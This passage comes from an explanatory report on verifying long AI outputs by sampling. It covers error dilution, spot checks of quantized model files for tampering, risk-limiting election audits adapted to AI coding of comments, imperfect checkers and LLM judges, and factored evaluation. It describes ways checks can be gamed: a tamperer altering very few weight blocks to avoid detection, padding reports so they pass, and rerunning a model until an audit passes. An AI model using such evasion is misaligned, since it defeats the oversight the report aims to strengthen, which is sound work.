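The simulations matched it closely. As the documents grew from 10 claims to 80, the PVP fell from 0.820 to 0.532 on FEVEROUS and from 0.818 to 0.533 on FEVER. More checks helped only a little, with the PVP rising from 0.550 to 0.667 when the number of checks went from three to ten and five of the 80 claims were bad.

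The two bad claims are the same in every row of the table, and the longer documents only add more true claims. Bańka and Chudziak call the resulting loss of information "dilution." A producer could exploit dilution by padding a bad report with easy facts to make it more likely to pass.

The padded document is better by error rate, though, because its share of bad claims falls from 20% to 2.5%. A user who looks up one random claim is less likely to be misled, but padding doesn't help a user who relies on the two bad claims. When Bańka and Chudziak instead kept bad claims at 20% of the total as the document grew, the PVP only fell from 0.819 to 0.761.

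The formula also gives the number of checks needed to reach a target PVP. With two bad claims and even prior odds, a PVP of 0.8 requires checking five of 10 claims, or 40 of 80. A PVP of 0.9 requires checking seven of 10, or 53 of 80. The number of checks must therefore grow roughly in proportion to the number of claims.

These experiments confirm the arithmetic but show less about AI reports, because random draws from labeled claims with a perfect checker were bound to agree with the formula. Bańka and Chudziak acknowledge that they didn't test documents written by language models or checks by real people and software. They also acknowledge that in real documents some claims matter more than others and errors may be correlated. The formula also requires the prior probability p and the number of errors f in a typical bad document, which a grader seldom knows.

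### Tampering with a model file

The same bound applies when somebody has planted the errors. Most people who run a language model on their own computer use a *quantized* copy, whose weights have been rounded to save space. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) considers a verifier checking whether the person who made the copy tampered with it. The verifier can pick blocks of 256 weights at random and recompute them from the original model.

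If m of the N blocks are altered and the verifier checks k, the probability of detection is between 1 − e^(−km/N) and km/N. A model with seven billion weights has about 27 million blocks. If 100 of them are altered, Liu and Tsai calculate that 95% detection needs at least 260,000 checks and that 810,000 are enough. The exact number is close to 800,000, or 3% of the file. If ten blocks were altered, the verifier would have to check 26% of the file, and if only one were altered, 95%.

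If the verifier draws blocks at random after a file has been tampered with, the tamperer can't choose blocks that will be skipped, but he can make detection less likely by altering very few. Liu and Tsai conclude that spot checks are weakest where detection matters most, and they prefer recomputing the whole file and comparing it with the copy. This takes little computation if the quantization gives identical results every time, but there is no comparable shortcut for checking a 400-step argument in ordinary prose.

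### If errors come in groups

One objection is that fatal errors rarely come alone. A model that gets a crucial step wrong has probably misunderstood something, so the argument should contain other errors that a sample could find. Where this is true, the second premise fails and sampling works much better than b/n suggests.

A random sample is more likely to catch an error when the artifact contains more of them, whether or not they are next to each other. A bad argument must contain about 19 wrong steps for 59 checks to expose it 95% of the time. The objection therefore holds only if arguments with one fatal error also have many other errors.

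In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians label 1,860 steps in 200 solutions that three leading models of the time had written, mostly to olympiad problems. The mathematicians marked 42% of the steps as wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only four of its 72 solutions were right throughout. If errors were independent, the overall accuracy of 58% and the average length of about nine steps would predict fewer than one flawless solution in 72. The errors were therefore concentrated in some solutions, and a reader who checked a few random steps of a bad one would probably have found an error.

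However, Pandit and colleagues also marked a step wrong if it followed from an earlier mistake. The reader in the running example doesn't, so the same mistake may give her only one wrong step to find.

Other measurements show much weaker grouping of errors. In the reasoning traces that *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) analyzes, models made an error in 3.1% of steps that followed a correct one and 8.9% of steps that followed a wrong one. The error rate nearly triples after a wrong step, but more than nine in ten errors are still followed by a correct step, and the average run of errors is only about 1.1 steps long.

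In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied biographies written by GPT-4o. Errors in adjacent facts had a correlation of only about 0.1, and errors further apart had almost none. When the researchers planted a false statement in the first sentence and let the model continue, the share of correct facts in the second sentence fell from 92.0% to 91.5%, but the share over the rest of the text as a whole didn't fall.

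Barkallah and colleagues' collections of flawed proofs are the closest to the reader's situation. Their 100 research papers had 109 known errors, counting only those the papers' authors disclosed. In 13 flawed research-level proofs by AI systems, expert referees found 24 errors, about two per proof. If the 400-step argument had two errors, a sample of 59 steps would miss both 73% of the time. Barkallah and colleagues left out one AI system because its proofs each contained many errors, and sampling would easily have shown that they were flawed.

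So grouping makes sampling work for producers whose bad work is bad throughout. It does little for a producer that is usually right but occasionally makes one serious mistake, as one would expect of a strong model. Some storage systems avoid this problem by forcing errors to spread. With the encoding in *Efficient Proofs of Retrievability with Public Verifiability for Dynamic Cloud Storage* (2016), for example, a server can't lose one block of a file without deleting half the blocks in its level, which a few random checks will catch.

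Grouping also weakens the calculation with independent steps, though not the b/n result, which doesn't assume independence. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) objects that (1 − ε)^N, which it attributes to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, is accurate only when errors are independent. If errors cluster, more arguments will be free of them at the same average rate, so a rate above 0.013% could be low enough.

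### If the producer has a good record

The reader may know how the model has performed before. Suppose 95% of its earlier arguments of this kind were sound, and each of the others had one fatal step. With p at 0.95, her 59 clean steps give a PVP of 95.7%. That may well be enough for her to act on, but 95 of those percentage points come from the model's record and less than one comes from her ten hours of reading. To reach 99% by checking more steps, she would need 324 clean steps in total.

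Somebody has to establish the record first. To show with 95% confidence that at least 95% of a model's arguments are sound, experts must check about 59 randomly chosen arguments in full and find them all correct. At 400 steps each, that is 23,600 steps, almost the same as the 23,400 calculated above. Graders can collect this much evidence across many arguments, but no single argument is long enough to contain it. The record applies only to similar work, because a new version of the model or a harder class of problems may have a different error rate.

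Without a record, the answer depends heavily on what she assumes. If she assumes beforehand that every number of wrong steps from 0 to 400 is equally likely, then after 59 clean steps the chance that all 400 are right is 60/401, or 15%. If she instead assumes even odds of no error or exactly one, the same sample gives a 54% chance that all 400 are right.

### If there are many artifacts

A journal or company that receives many arguments can pool its checks. Suppose a journal receives 400 arguments of 400 steps each, and a reader checks 59 random steps in each argument and finds no errors. If the batch contained 19 errors, the chance of missing them all would be at most 0.8525^19, or 4.8%. The journal can therefore be 95% confident that the batch contains at most 18 errors, so at least 382 of the 400 arguments are entirely correct.

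This is a strong result, and it takes no more than the ten hours per argument that the journal was already spending. It suits anyone whose gains and losses average out over the batch, such as an insurer or a company deciding whether to keep using a model. For them, each bad argument is one loss among 400, so the total loss is again proportional to the number of bad arguments. The result is much less useful to someone who wants to build on argument number 212. They learn that it is probably sound, because most of the batch is, but not whether it is one of the 18 that may be bad.

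The limit on errors in the batch comes from the random draw, so it holds however the errors are related. Predicting the producer's future work is harder. *VeRA* (2026) audited 220 computer-generated mathematics questions with their answers, and all of them passed. Of these, 209 were new variants of existing questions. If each variant counts as an independent trial, the generator's error rate is below 1.4% with 95% confidence. But variants of the same question share the program that computes their answers, so one faulty program could produce several wrong answers. Counting each of the 149 families of variants once raises the limit to 2.0%. If a model reuses the same lemma in many arguments, a grader who wants to predict whether the model's next argument will be correct should likewise count those arguments as fewer trials.

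## Election audits test an outcome instead of an error rate

An election office needs to know that the declared winner got the most votes. A few hundred misread ballots matter only if they are enough to change who won. Risk-limiting audits test the outcome directly. Stark (2020), in *Sets of Half-Average Nulls Generate Risk-Limiting Audits*, traces them to his own papers of 2008 and 2009. About fifteen US states now require or allow them, according to Ek, Blom and colleagues (2025), in *Doing More With Less*. They are the best-developed method for checking a conclusion that can hold despite some errors.

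### What the audit promises

In a *risk-limiting audit*, officials draw paper ballots at random and read them by eye. If the sample gives strong evidence that the reported winner won, they confirm the result. Otherwise, they keep going until they have counted every ballot by hand, and the hand count decides the outcome. The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit confirms a wrong outcome. *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits* (Lindeman and Stark, 2012) stresses that this limit holds whatever made the outcome wrong, including software bugs and fraud.

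A risk limit of 5% means that an audit has at most a 5% chance of failing to correct a wrong result, not that 5% of audited results are wrong. Suppose officials audit 1,000 elections, and the machines named the wrong winner in ten of them. The audits won't change the other 990 results, because even a full hand count would confirm them. They will correct at least 9.5 of the ten wrong results on average.

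### A two-candidate audit, ballot by ballot

The simplest version is a *ballot-polling audit*, which needs only the reported result from the voting machines. *BRAVO* (Lindeman, Stark and Yates, 2012) describes the version that officials have tried most. Suppose the machines report that Alice beat Bob with a share s of 60%, and the risk limit is 5%.

1. The auditor writes down a number T, which starts at 1.
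2. She draws a ballot at random. If it is for Alice, she multiplies T by 2s, which is 1.2. If it is for Bob, she multiplies T by 2(1 − s), which is 0.8. She skips ballots without a valid vote.
3. If T has reached 1 divided by the risk limit, which is 20, she confirms the result. If not, she draws again.

A drawn ballot has a 60% chance of being for Alice if the report is right and a 50% chance if the election was a tie, and the ratio of those chances is 1.2. T therefore measures how many times as likely the ballots drawn so far are under the reported result as under a tie.

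If six of the first ten ballots are for Alice, T is 1.22. With 60 of 100 it is 7.5, and with 90 of 150 it is 20.5, which is enough to stop. An auditor whose first 17 ballots were all for Alice could also stop there. If the election were a tie, the auditor would expect about 50 votes for each candidate in the first 100 ballots, which would bring T down to 0.13. In Lindeman and Stark's version, the auditor goes straight to a full count once T gets very low.

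If the reported share is accurate, an audit of a 60% winner takes about 150 ballots on average. For a 52% winner, the average is about 3,750, because the multipliers are only 1.04 and 0.96 and each ballot provides much less evidence. Some audits need many more ballots than the average. *Bernoulli Ballot Polling* (Ottoboni, Bernhard and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a first sample has to be two to four times the average to give a 90% chance of finishing without a second.

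### Why she may stop as soon as T reaches 20

The auditor checks T after every ballot, so she has hundreds of chances to stop at a lucky moment. Running an ordinary 5% test each time would be the same mistake as resubmitting a failed artifact until it passes, and it would raise her real risk far above 5%.

T avoids this because it behaves like a fair bet when the election was a tie. In a tie, half of the ballots multiply T by 1.2 and half multiply it by 0.8, so the average multiplier is 1 regardless of which ballots were drawn earlier. Statisticians call a sequence with this property a martingale, and one used to test a hypothesis a *test martingale*.

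A gambler starts with $1, makes only fair bets, never goes into debt, and quits if she reaches $20. No system makes fair bets profitable, so she can't end with more than $1 on average. If she reached $20 more than one time in 20, those wins alone would bring her average above $1, so her chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5%. This result is known as Ville's inequality, and the 5% limit applies to the whole audit. If Bob actually won, the bet is worse than fair. With 45% of the votes for Alice, for example, the average multiplier is 0.98.

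*RiLACS* (Waudby-Smith, Stark and Ramdas, 2021) turns the same idea into a running lower limit on the winner's share. At a 5% risk limit, there is a 95% chance that this lower limit stays correct throughout the draw, and the auditor can confirm the result once it passes 50%. She can also keep drawing ballots for extra assurance, or order a full count for any reason, without raising the risk. The reader of the 400-step argument has less freedom, because her limit of 18 wrong steps assumes that she settled on 59 checks beforehand.

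### The margin sets the cost

If m is the winner's lead as a share of the votes and α is the risk limit, the average number of ballots is roughly

2 × ln(1/α) / m²

At a 5% risk limit this is about 6/m² ballots, so halving the lead quadruples the number to check. The number of voters doesn't appear in the formula, for the same reason that an artifact's length hardly affects the limit on its error rate. In 2008, Californians cast 13.7 million ballots in the presidential election, and Barack Obama reportedly won 61.1% of the vote. Lindeman and Stark calculate that an audit with a 10% risk limit could have confirmed his win by checking about 97 ballots.

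*The ATHENA Class of Risk-Limiting Ballot Polling Audits* (2020) gives the size of the first sample that would have had a 90% chance of settling each state's 2016 presidential contest. Using the BRAVO method, California needed 99 draws because the lead there was 32 points. Arizona had far fewer voters but needed 7,227 draws because its lead was under four points.

BRAVO has a weakness when the machines report the right winner but exaggerate the lead. *ClipAudit* (2017) explains that if the winner's true share is closer to a tie than to the reported share, the audit will typically end in a full count. If Alice's reported share is 60%, T tends to shrink whenever her true share is below about 55%, even if she won. Lindeman and Stark allow for small exaggerations by using a share one percentage point below the reported one, but this increases the number of ballots needed in close contests. Even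 at a 10% risk limit, their audit of a 52% winner examines 3,860 ballots on average.

*ALPHA* (2022), also by Stark, replaces the reported share with an estimate that the auditor updates from the ballots she has already seen. She fixes the estimate before each draw, so the next ballot is still a fair bet if the election was a tie. The method also works when she never draws the same ballot twice. This helps in small elections, where each ballot she reads noticeably reduces the number left.

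### Checking the machine's reading of each ballot

A *comparison audit* uses more information. The voting system has to publish how it read each ballot, and the auditor compares that record with the paper. *ALPHA* likens this to checking an expense report, where the auditor first makes sure that the entries add up to the total, then compares some of them with the receipts.

Lindeman and Stark give the example of a contest with 10,000 ballots, 4,000 for the winner and 3,500 for the runner-up, a lead of 5% of all ballots. At a 10% risk limit, the auditor can stop after 96 ballots if the machine read all of them correctly. If the machine recorded a vote for the winner on one ballot that the voter had left blank, she needs 124. If it recorded one vote for the runner-up as a vote for the winner, she needs 236, because that error changes the lead by two votes and should almost never happen on a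 working machine. Errors that hurt the winner lower the number, but by less. Under BRAVO's rule, a ballot-polling audit of the same contest would take about 1,400 ballots on average.

In ballot polling, the auditor often draws votes for the loser even when the result is right, so she needs many ballots to tell a small lead from a tie. In a comparison audit, she expects every ballot to match the machine's record of it. To turn a tie into a lead of m, the machine must have misread at least a share m/2 of the ballots. By the rule of three, 3 ÷ (m/2), or 6/m, checks without a mismatch exclude that at the 5% level. The number of ballots she needs therefore grows with 1/m, instead of 1/m² as in ballot polling.

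The table shows both methods at a 5% risk limit for a large two-candidate election in which every ballot has a valid vote. The last column adapts Lindeman and Stark's rule, which is slightly stricter than the rule of three.

| Winner's share | Lead | Ballot polling, on average | Comparison, if every ballot matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 150 | 32 |
| 55% | 10% | 600 | 63 |
| 52.5% | 5% | 2,400 | 125 |
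| 52% | 4% | 3,750 | 156 |
| 51% | 2% | 15,000 | 312 |

A comparison audit thus checks whether the error rate is too low to have changed the outcome. The auditor doesn't have to decide in the abstract whether 2% of wrong readings is acceptable, because the winner's lead determines how many errors the result can tolerate.

### Turning other elections into averages

Many elections are more complicated than a race between Alice and Bob. Stark's SHANGRLA framework, named after the title of his 2020 paper, reduces a wide range of them to a single question, whether the average of a list of numbers is greater than one half.

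An *assorter* is a rule that assigns each ballot a number. In a contest between Alice and Bob, it assigns 1 to a ballot for Alice, 0 to a ballot for Bob and 1/2 to any other ballot. The average over all ballots is above 1/2 exactly when Alice got more votes. If a measure needs two thirds of the vote, the rule assigns 3/4 to a yes, 0 to a no and 1/2 to an invalid ballot, so the average is 1/2 when the yes vote is exactly two thirds. A claim that an assorter's average is above 1/2 is called an *assertion*, and an auditor can test it with *ALPHA* or any other valid method.

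If five candidates run for two seats, each of the two winners must have beaten each of the three losers, which makes six assertions. The auditor checks all six with the same random sample of ballots, and the audit ends only when every assertion has passed. The auditor doesn't need to correct for running six tests, because if the outcome is wrong, at least one assertion is false, and the chance that this assertion passes is already at most the risk limit.

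Ranked-choice elections, in which officials eliminate candidates one by one and transfer their votes, are harder to audit. *RAIRE* (Blom, Stuckey and Teague, 2019) reduces the audit to a set of two-way comparisons that, if all true, guarantee that the reported winner won. These comparisons may be stricter than necessary, so the audit can lead to a full count even when the reported winner is correct.

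Blom, Budurushi and colleagues (2021), in *Assertion-Based Approaches to Auditing Complex Elections, with Application to Party-List Proportional Elections*, show how to audit any condition that compares weighted sums of votes. In simulated audits with data from the German state of Hesse, they confirmed most of each party's seats with a reasonable number of ballots. The seats that depended on rounding generally had very small margins and needed large samples.

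The framework also covers missing ballots. The auditor counts each one in the way least favorable to the reported winner, much as the reader of the 400-step argument should count a step she can't judge as an error.

### Counting mismatches

Ek and colleagues study a simpler audit that checks only whether each machine reading matches its ballot, not which candidate an error favored. They start from the smallest number of wrong readings that could change the outcome, which is half the lead in a two-candidate contest. If the audit gives convincing evidence that fewer readings than that are wrong, the reported outcome is right.

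This *mismatch-based audit* is easy to explain and works even for elections where nobody can say exactly what effect each error has. In error-free simulations of some Scottish council elections with three or four seats per ward, it needed between 47 and 168 ballots. There had been no efficient risk-limiting audit for these elections.

However, it treats every error as the worst possible one. A misreading that took a vote from the winner counts against the result, even though correcting it would increase the winner's lead. Ek and colleagues found that once the share of mismatches approaches the level that could change the outcome, the audit usually ends in a full count, while an ordinary comparison audit may still finish early.

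### Fifty thousand public comments

Suppose a government agency asks the public about a new rail line and receives 50,000 comments. A language model codes 26,000 as favorable and 24,000 as unfavorable, then reports that most are favorable. Like the earlier count of 400 customer comments, this conclusion has a margin. It would take 1,000 wrong codes, all in the same direction, to turn a tie into this result. Applying election methods to AI coding in this way is an inference, not a finding from a trial on real comments.

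If a person needs a minute per comment, reading all 50,000 takes 833 hours. She could ignore the model's codes and sample comments as a ballot-polling audit samples ballots, which at a 5% risk limit would take about 3,750 comments, or 62 hours, on average. Or she could compare the codes with her own readings. Ek and colleagues simulated audits based on mismatches between the two with the same proportions, using 50,000 records and an outcome that could change if 2% of the readings were wrong.

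| Share of readings that are wrong | Average number checked |
|---|---|
| None | 153 |
| 0.1% | 194 |
| 0.3% | 296 |
| 1% | 1,570 |

These error rates suit a machine that reads filled-in ovals, but a model that has to interpret sarcasm and half-hearted support will probably make more mistakes. Suppose it gets 6% of the comments wrong, half in each direction. The conclusion is still right because the errors cancel, but the mismatch-based audit would require the agency to read all 50,000 comments, because 6% is above the 2% that could change the outcome.

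An audit requires much less reading if it accounts for the direction of each error. With the SHANGRLA version of a comparison audit, the auditor could multiply T by 1.006 for each correct code, by 0.70 for an unfavorable comment that the model coded as favorable, and by 1.31 for the opposite error. If the conclusion were false, these multipliers would average at most 1, so the risk limit holds. If the model makes each type of error on 3% of comments, T reaches 20 after about 950 comments on average, or 16 hours of reading. This is six times as much reading as a flawless coder would require, but a quarter as much as polling would.

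If all the errors were unfavorable comments coded as favorable, 3,000 of the 26,000 favorable codes would be wrong and most comments would really be unfavorable. The same multipliers would then bring T down to about 0.05 within 200 comments. The error rate is 6% in both cases, so a grader who measured only the error rate could not tell whether the conclusion was right.

### What the comments need in common with ballots

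The method carries over only if there is a trustworthy record to compare with, a conclusion with a margin, and readiness to check everything.

The comments are the record, but they are less clear than ballots. Someone may write that the line is a fine idea if it avoids the park. Lindeman and Stark insist that election officials agree on how to interpret marks before the audit starts, and the agency would need similar rules for conditional support. If two careful readers would still code 5% of the comments differently, and mostly in the same direction, a lead of 4% could depend on which of them codes the comments.

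Even perfect rules would only show that the model counted the comments correctly. If a campaign group sent in 5,000 copies of one letter, the agency would have to deal with that separately. Stark makes the same point about elections. An audit checks the count against the paper record, so it can't limit the risk of a wrong winner if that record is unreliable. Many statements in AI reports, such as a forecast that the line will pay for itself in 20 years, have no such record to check against.

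Besides the margin, the audit needs a limit on how much one error can change it. A miscoded comment can change the lead by at most two votes. Stark calls such a limit essential, because without one, a single extreme error could reverse the result, and ruling that out would take an enormous sample. For example, if the model had added up the financial losses that residents claimed, one misplaced decimal point might account for most of the total.

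Different conclusions in the same report can also have very different margins. Suppose the model adds that a majority in one district is in favor, based on 2,010 favorable comments out of 4,000. Ten wrong codes could have turned a tie into that lead. Even if she found no errors, the auditor would have to read more than 1,000 comments from that district, which is more than she needs for the whole country.

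She must also be ready to read all 50,000 if T never reaches 20. An agency that can't read them all may still run the audit and report that it could not confirm the conclusion. The chance of confirming a false conclusion would still be at most 5%, but nobody would learn the right answer, as they would from a full count. The agency might then be tempted to have the model recode the comments until an audit passes.

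*New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (Karov and Naor, 2023) adapts the method to censuses, where a full recount is hardly realistic. In countries that give each region seats by population, the audit tests whether a census produced the right allocation, using the smaller survey that many governments already run afterward to check the census. The audit reports the risk level at which the allocation could be approved, and officials have to decide whether that level is acceptable.

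### Why this does not help with a proof

The 400-step argument meets the first requirement fairly well, since a competent reader can judge each step against the ones it cites. It fails the second because its margin is zero. A mismatch-based audit with a 5% risk limit would therefore have to check 380 of the 400 steps and find no mismatches.

Elections can be this fragile too. Ek and colleagues give an example with 60 ranked ballots in which Dee beats Ali by 30 votes to 26 in the last round. Changing one ballot alters which candidate drops out first, and after the transfers Ali wins by 41 to 19. Anyone who looked only at the final count would think the result could survive an error. Similarly, when a report builds its conclusion in stages, the conclusion can look well supported at the end but depend on a very close call near the beginning.

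SHANGRLA requires all of its assertions to be true, just as a proof requires every step to be valid. But each SHANGRLA assertion is about an average over thousands of ballots, so a few hundred random ballots provide evidence on all of them at once. In a proof, each assertion is about a single step, and checking 399 of 400 steps doesn't show whether the remaining one is valid.

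## When the checker makes mistakes

The limits so far assume that the checker recognizes every wrong unit she reads and never calls a correct one wrong. Real checkers make both kinds of mistake. A checker's *sensitivity* is the chance that she recognizes a wrong unit as wrong, and her *false-alarm rate* is the chance that she calls a correct unit wrong. Medical papers usually report *specificity* instead, which is one minus the false-alarm rate.

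Suppose 2% of the units in a long artifact are wrong, and the checker has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Among 10,000 units, she flags 160 of the 200 wrong ones and 490 of the 9,800 correct ones. Her 650 flags make up 6.5% of all units, more than three times the true error rate. About three quarters of them are false alarms, because almost everything she reads is correct.

If the artifact were much worse, she would underestimate its error rate instead. With 40% of the units wrong, she would flag only 35%. Her two kinds of mistake cancel when exactly 20% are wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the same reversal for language models that grade answers. (The paper defines sensitivity over correct answers, whereas this report defines it over wrong units.) In its example, a judge model passes 30% of wrong answers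 and fails 10% of correct ones. It would score a model with 90% accuracy at 84% and a model with 60% accuracy at 66%, so a gap of 30 points would look like 18.

### Correcting the count

If s is the sensitivity, a the false-alarm rate and p the true error rate, then

share flagged = s × p + a × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (share flagged − a) / (s − a)

In the example, the corrected rate is (6.5% − 5%) / (80% − 5%), or 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) reviews it for epidemiologists.

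The correction is exact only if the grader knows s and a exactly. Usually she has to estimate them by testing the checker on units whose status is already known. Suppose she tests it on 100 wrong units and 100 correct ones, and it flags 80% of the wrong units and 5% of the correct ones. With so few correct units, a checker whose real false-alarm rate is 3% or 7% could easily have produced the same result. At 3%, the 6.5% flag rate would mean that 4.5% of the units are wrong. At 7%, the formula gives −0.7%, which is impossible.

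If the checker flagged 65 of 1,000 units and the two rates were known, the standard error of the corrected estimate would be 1.0 percentage point. With each rate estimated from 100 units, it would be 3.0 points. Checking more of the artifact would hardly help, because even an unlimited number of checks would leave a standard error of 2.8 points. Nearly all of that comes from uncertainty in the false-alarm rate. When errors are rare, a small mistake in that rate affects the estimate more than a large mistake in the rate at which the checker catches errors.

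In an HIV survey that Edwards and colleagues use as an example, 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. The standard error would be 1.6 points if the test's accuracy were known exactly. The added uncertainty comes mainly from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from 32 uninfected people, one of whom tested positive.

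A very large sample doesn't solve the problem either. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, reconsidered a Spanish survey in which about 5% of 61,075 people tested positive for coronavirus antibodies. The test's sensitivity was between 70% and 91%, and its false-alarm rate was between 0% and 3.5%. Depending on the true rates, the share of the population that had been infected could be anywhere from 1.7% to 7.2%.

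Dividing by s − a magnifies each of these uncertainties. With rates of 80% and 5%, the divisor is 0.75. If a checker flags 30% of wrong units and 20% of correct ones, the divisor is only 0.1, so an error of one point in the share flagged becomes an error of ten points in the estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can widen sharply when the two rates are this close. If the rates are equal, the checker's flags carry no information.

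Better checkers need less calibration. For the fairly weak judge model described above, Lee and colleagues calculate that getting an interval narrower than ten points can take about 200 human-graded answers, even if the model grades an unlimited number. They suggest starting with about ten answers known to be correct and ten known to be wrong, then choosing most of the rest from whichever kind contributes more to the uncertainty.

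### A clean sample from a fallible reader

Suppose the reader of the 400-step argument raises no false alarms but overlooks some errors. She reads 59 steps and finds nothing wrong. *Pooled samples and eDNA-based detection can facilitate the "clean trade" of aquatic animals*, a paper on screening animal shipments for infection, gives the exact formula for the probability of this result. For each number of wrong steps her sample might contain, the formula multiplies the probability of drawing that many by the probability of overlooking them all, then adds up the products.

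With a single fatal step, the detection probability reduces to s × b/n, because the checker draws the step with probability b/n and then recognizes it with probability s.

| Sensitivity | Most steps that could be wrong after 59 clean checks | Chance of finding one fatal step in 59 checks | Chance if she reads all 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18 (4.5%) | 14.8% | 100% |
| 80% | 23 (5.8%) | 11.8% | 80% |
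| 50% | 38 (9.5%) | 7.4% | 50% |
| 20% | 97 (24%) | 3.0% | 20% |

A sensitivity of 80% raises the limit on the error rate only slightly. It matters more for the fatal step, because a checker can read the whole argument and still miss it. *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* makes the same point about herds of animals. Being certain that a herd is free from infection would require a perfect test on every animal, and no perfect test exists.

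If the checker wrongly flags 5% of correct steps, she will find no fault in 59 steps of a flawless argument only 4.8% of the time. A plan that allows no errors would therefore reject almost every argument, even flawless ones. Rechecking the steps she flagged solves this and takes little work, because there are only about three. Her oversights are harder to correct because they are hidden among the steps she passed.

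She could read every step in her sample twice. If her mistakes on the two readings were independent, she would overlook a wrong step only 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time, and her sensitivity would rise to 96%. But suppose 15% of wrong steps contain mistakes she doesn't understand, and she recognizes 94% of the others on each reading. Her sensitivity on one reading is again 80%. A second reading raises it to just under 85%, and further readings add almost nothing because she will never recognize the remaining 15%.

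Rereading is a poor use of her ten hours, even if her mistakes on the two readings are independent. If the argument has a single fatal step, she has an 11.8% chance of finding it by reading 59 steps once, but a 7% chance by reading 29 steps twice. She does better to read new steps until she has read the whole argument, unless she knows that some steps matter more than others.

Combining several people's verdicts can reduce both kinds of mistake. In *Characteristic Curves for Multiple-Inspector Sampling Plans with Inspection Errors*, Maisano, Ferrara and Franceschini (2025) studied inspectors who examine the same units without knowing one another's verdicts. Majority vote worked well even with moderate to high error rates, while requiring unanimity was far too strict unless mistakes were very rare. With the rates used above, three independent readers deciding by majority vote would catch 90%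 of wrong steps and object to 0.7% of correct ones. If a single objection were enough, they would catch 99% of wrong steps but object to 14% of correct ones.

These figures also depend on the checkers' errors being independent. Three readers who learned the subject from the same textbook may share its misconceptions, and three runs of the same language model probably have even more errors in common.

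### Steps that are beyond the reader

Counting unsettled steps as errors protects the reader only when she notices that she can't judge a step. A long proof by a capable model can contain steps that she wrongly thinks she has followed.

Suppose 360 of the argument's 400 steps are ordinary and 40 are very hard. The checker recognizes 95% of errors in the ordinary steps and 20% of errors in the hard ones. If eight steps are wrong and six of those are hard, her average sensitivity to the eight errors is 39%. If she checks 59 steps at random, she has a 3% chance of finding a given fatal error in a hard step.

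A calibration test may not show that the checker's sensitivity is lower on steps that are hard to judge. Measuring sensitivity requires steps known to be wrong, and these are mostly steps people can judge themselves. She would probably score close to 95% on such a test and apply that figure to the whole argument. If the work is beyond every available expert, nobody can measure her sensitivity on the steps where it is likely to be lowest.

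For the correction formula, Edwards and colleagues likewise require rates that carry over from the calibration data to the main study. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction for a classifier that compared items from scientific reviews. It estimated the rates from 164 pairs and lists as a limitation that it assumed they were constant across all 65,704. An impossible result, such as a negative error rate, can show that the assumed rates don't fit, but they may also be wrong when the result is plausible.

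*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a case in which no correction was possible. A language model that monitored customer transactions recognized only about a fifth of known kinds of defect. It flagged nothing in one batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With no flags, the corrected estimate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity. If the model had an independent 20% chance of recognizing each defect, it would miss all 23 less than 1% of the time. Its sensitivity in that batch was therefore probably below 20%, or its misses had a common cause.

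### Judging one step at a time

A reader who finds an argument too hard to judge may still be able to judge small pieces of it. William Saunders and four colleagues at the research organization Ought tested this in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) and called the method *factored evaluation*.

An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then built a case for the claim, even if it was false, from subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against it. Each judge saw only one step of the case, not the review, and estimated how likely that step was to be valid. If the judges thought any step was invalid, the method rejected the claim.

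Ought analyzed 2,722 judgments on 49 claims, 24 of them true. Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With the most detailed cases, averaging about four steps, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but also 14 of the 24 true ones. Its accuracy was 69% under a rule for combining judgments that Ought chose after seeing the data, and 59% under another reasonable rule.

Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the pieces were often still too hard to judge. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that he stressed the film's politics and that he was excited to see it spread. But he was excited about its artistic treatment of history, and the judges did not notice that the case for the claim never connected his excitement to the politics. Under the rule used to study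 the failures, the method accepted nine false claims, and in eight of them the judges did not notice missing evidence.

The experiment was small and exploratory. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the cases, and the results could not show whether more detailed cases helped.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarizes later research on helping weaker judges. In several experiments, judges were more accurate when two models argued for opposing answers than when a single model argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. Critiques written by a model helped people find flaws they would otherwise have missed. In fact-checking, however, explanations from language models made people faster but led them to accept wrong answers that seemed convincing.

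### How many small checks to make

Zhang and colleagues ask when a person with limited time can rely on small checks of this kind. A language model, the *prover*, makes a claim and supplies any details that the person, the *verifier*, asks for. The verifier chooses what to check and rejects the claim if any check fails. Each passed check raises a running score, which works like T in the election audit. She accepts the claim if the score reaches a threshold fixed beforehand and rejects it if she runs out of time first.

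The checker sets two error targets, one for the chance of accepting a false claim and one for the chance of rejecting a true one. The first theorem says that her chance of ever accepting a false claim stays below the first target, however cleverly the model answers. It requires known minimums for the chance that a check exposes a false claim and the chance that she carries out the check correctly. The second theorem says that her chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all the rounds, of the chance that the model answers adequately and the chance that she checks correctly. It also requires that she have enough time to reach the threshold.

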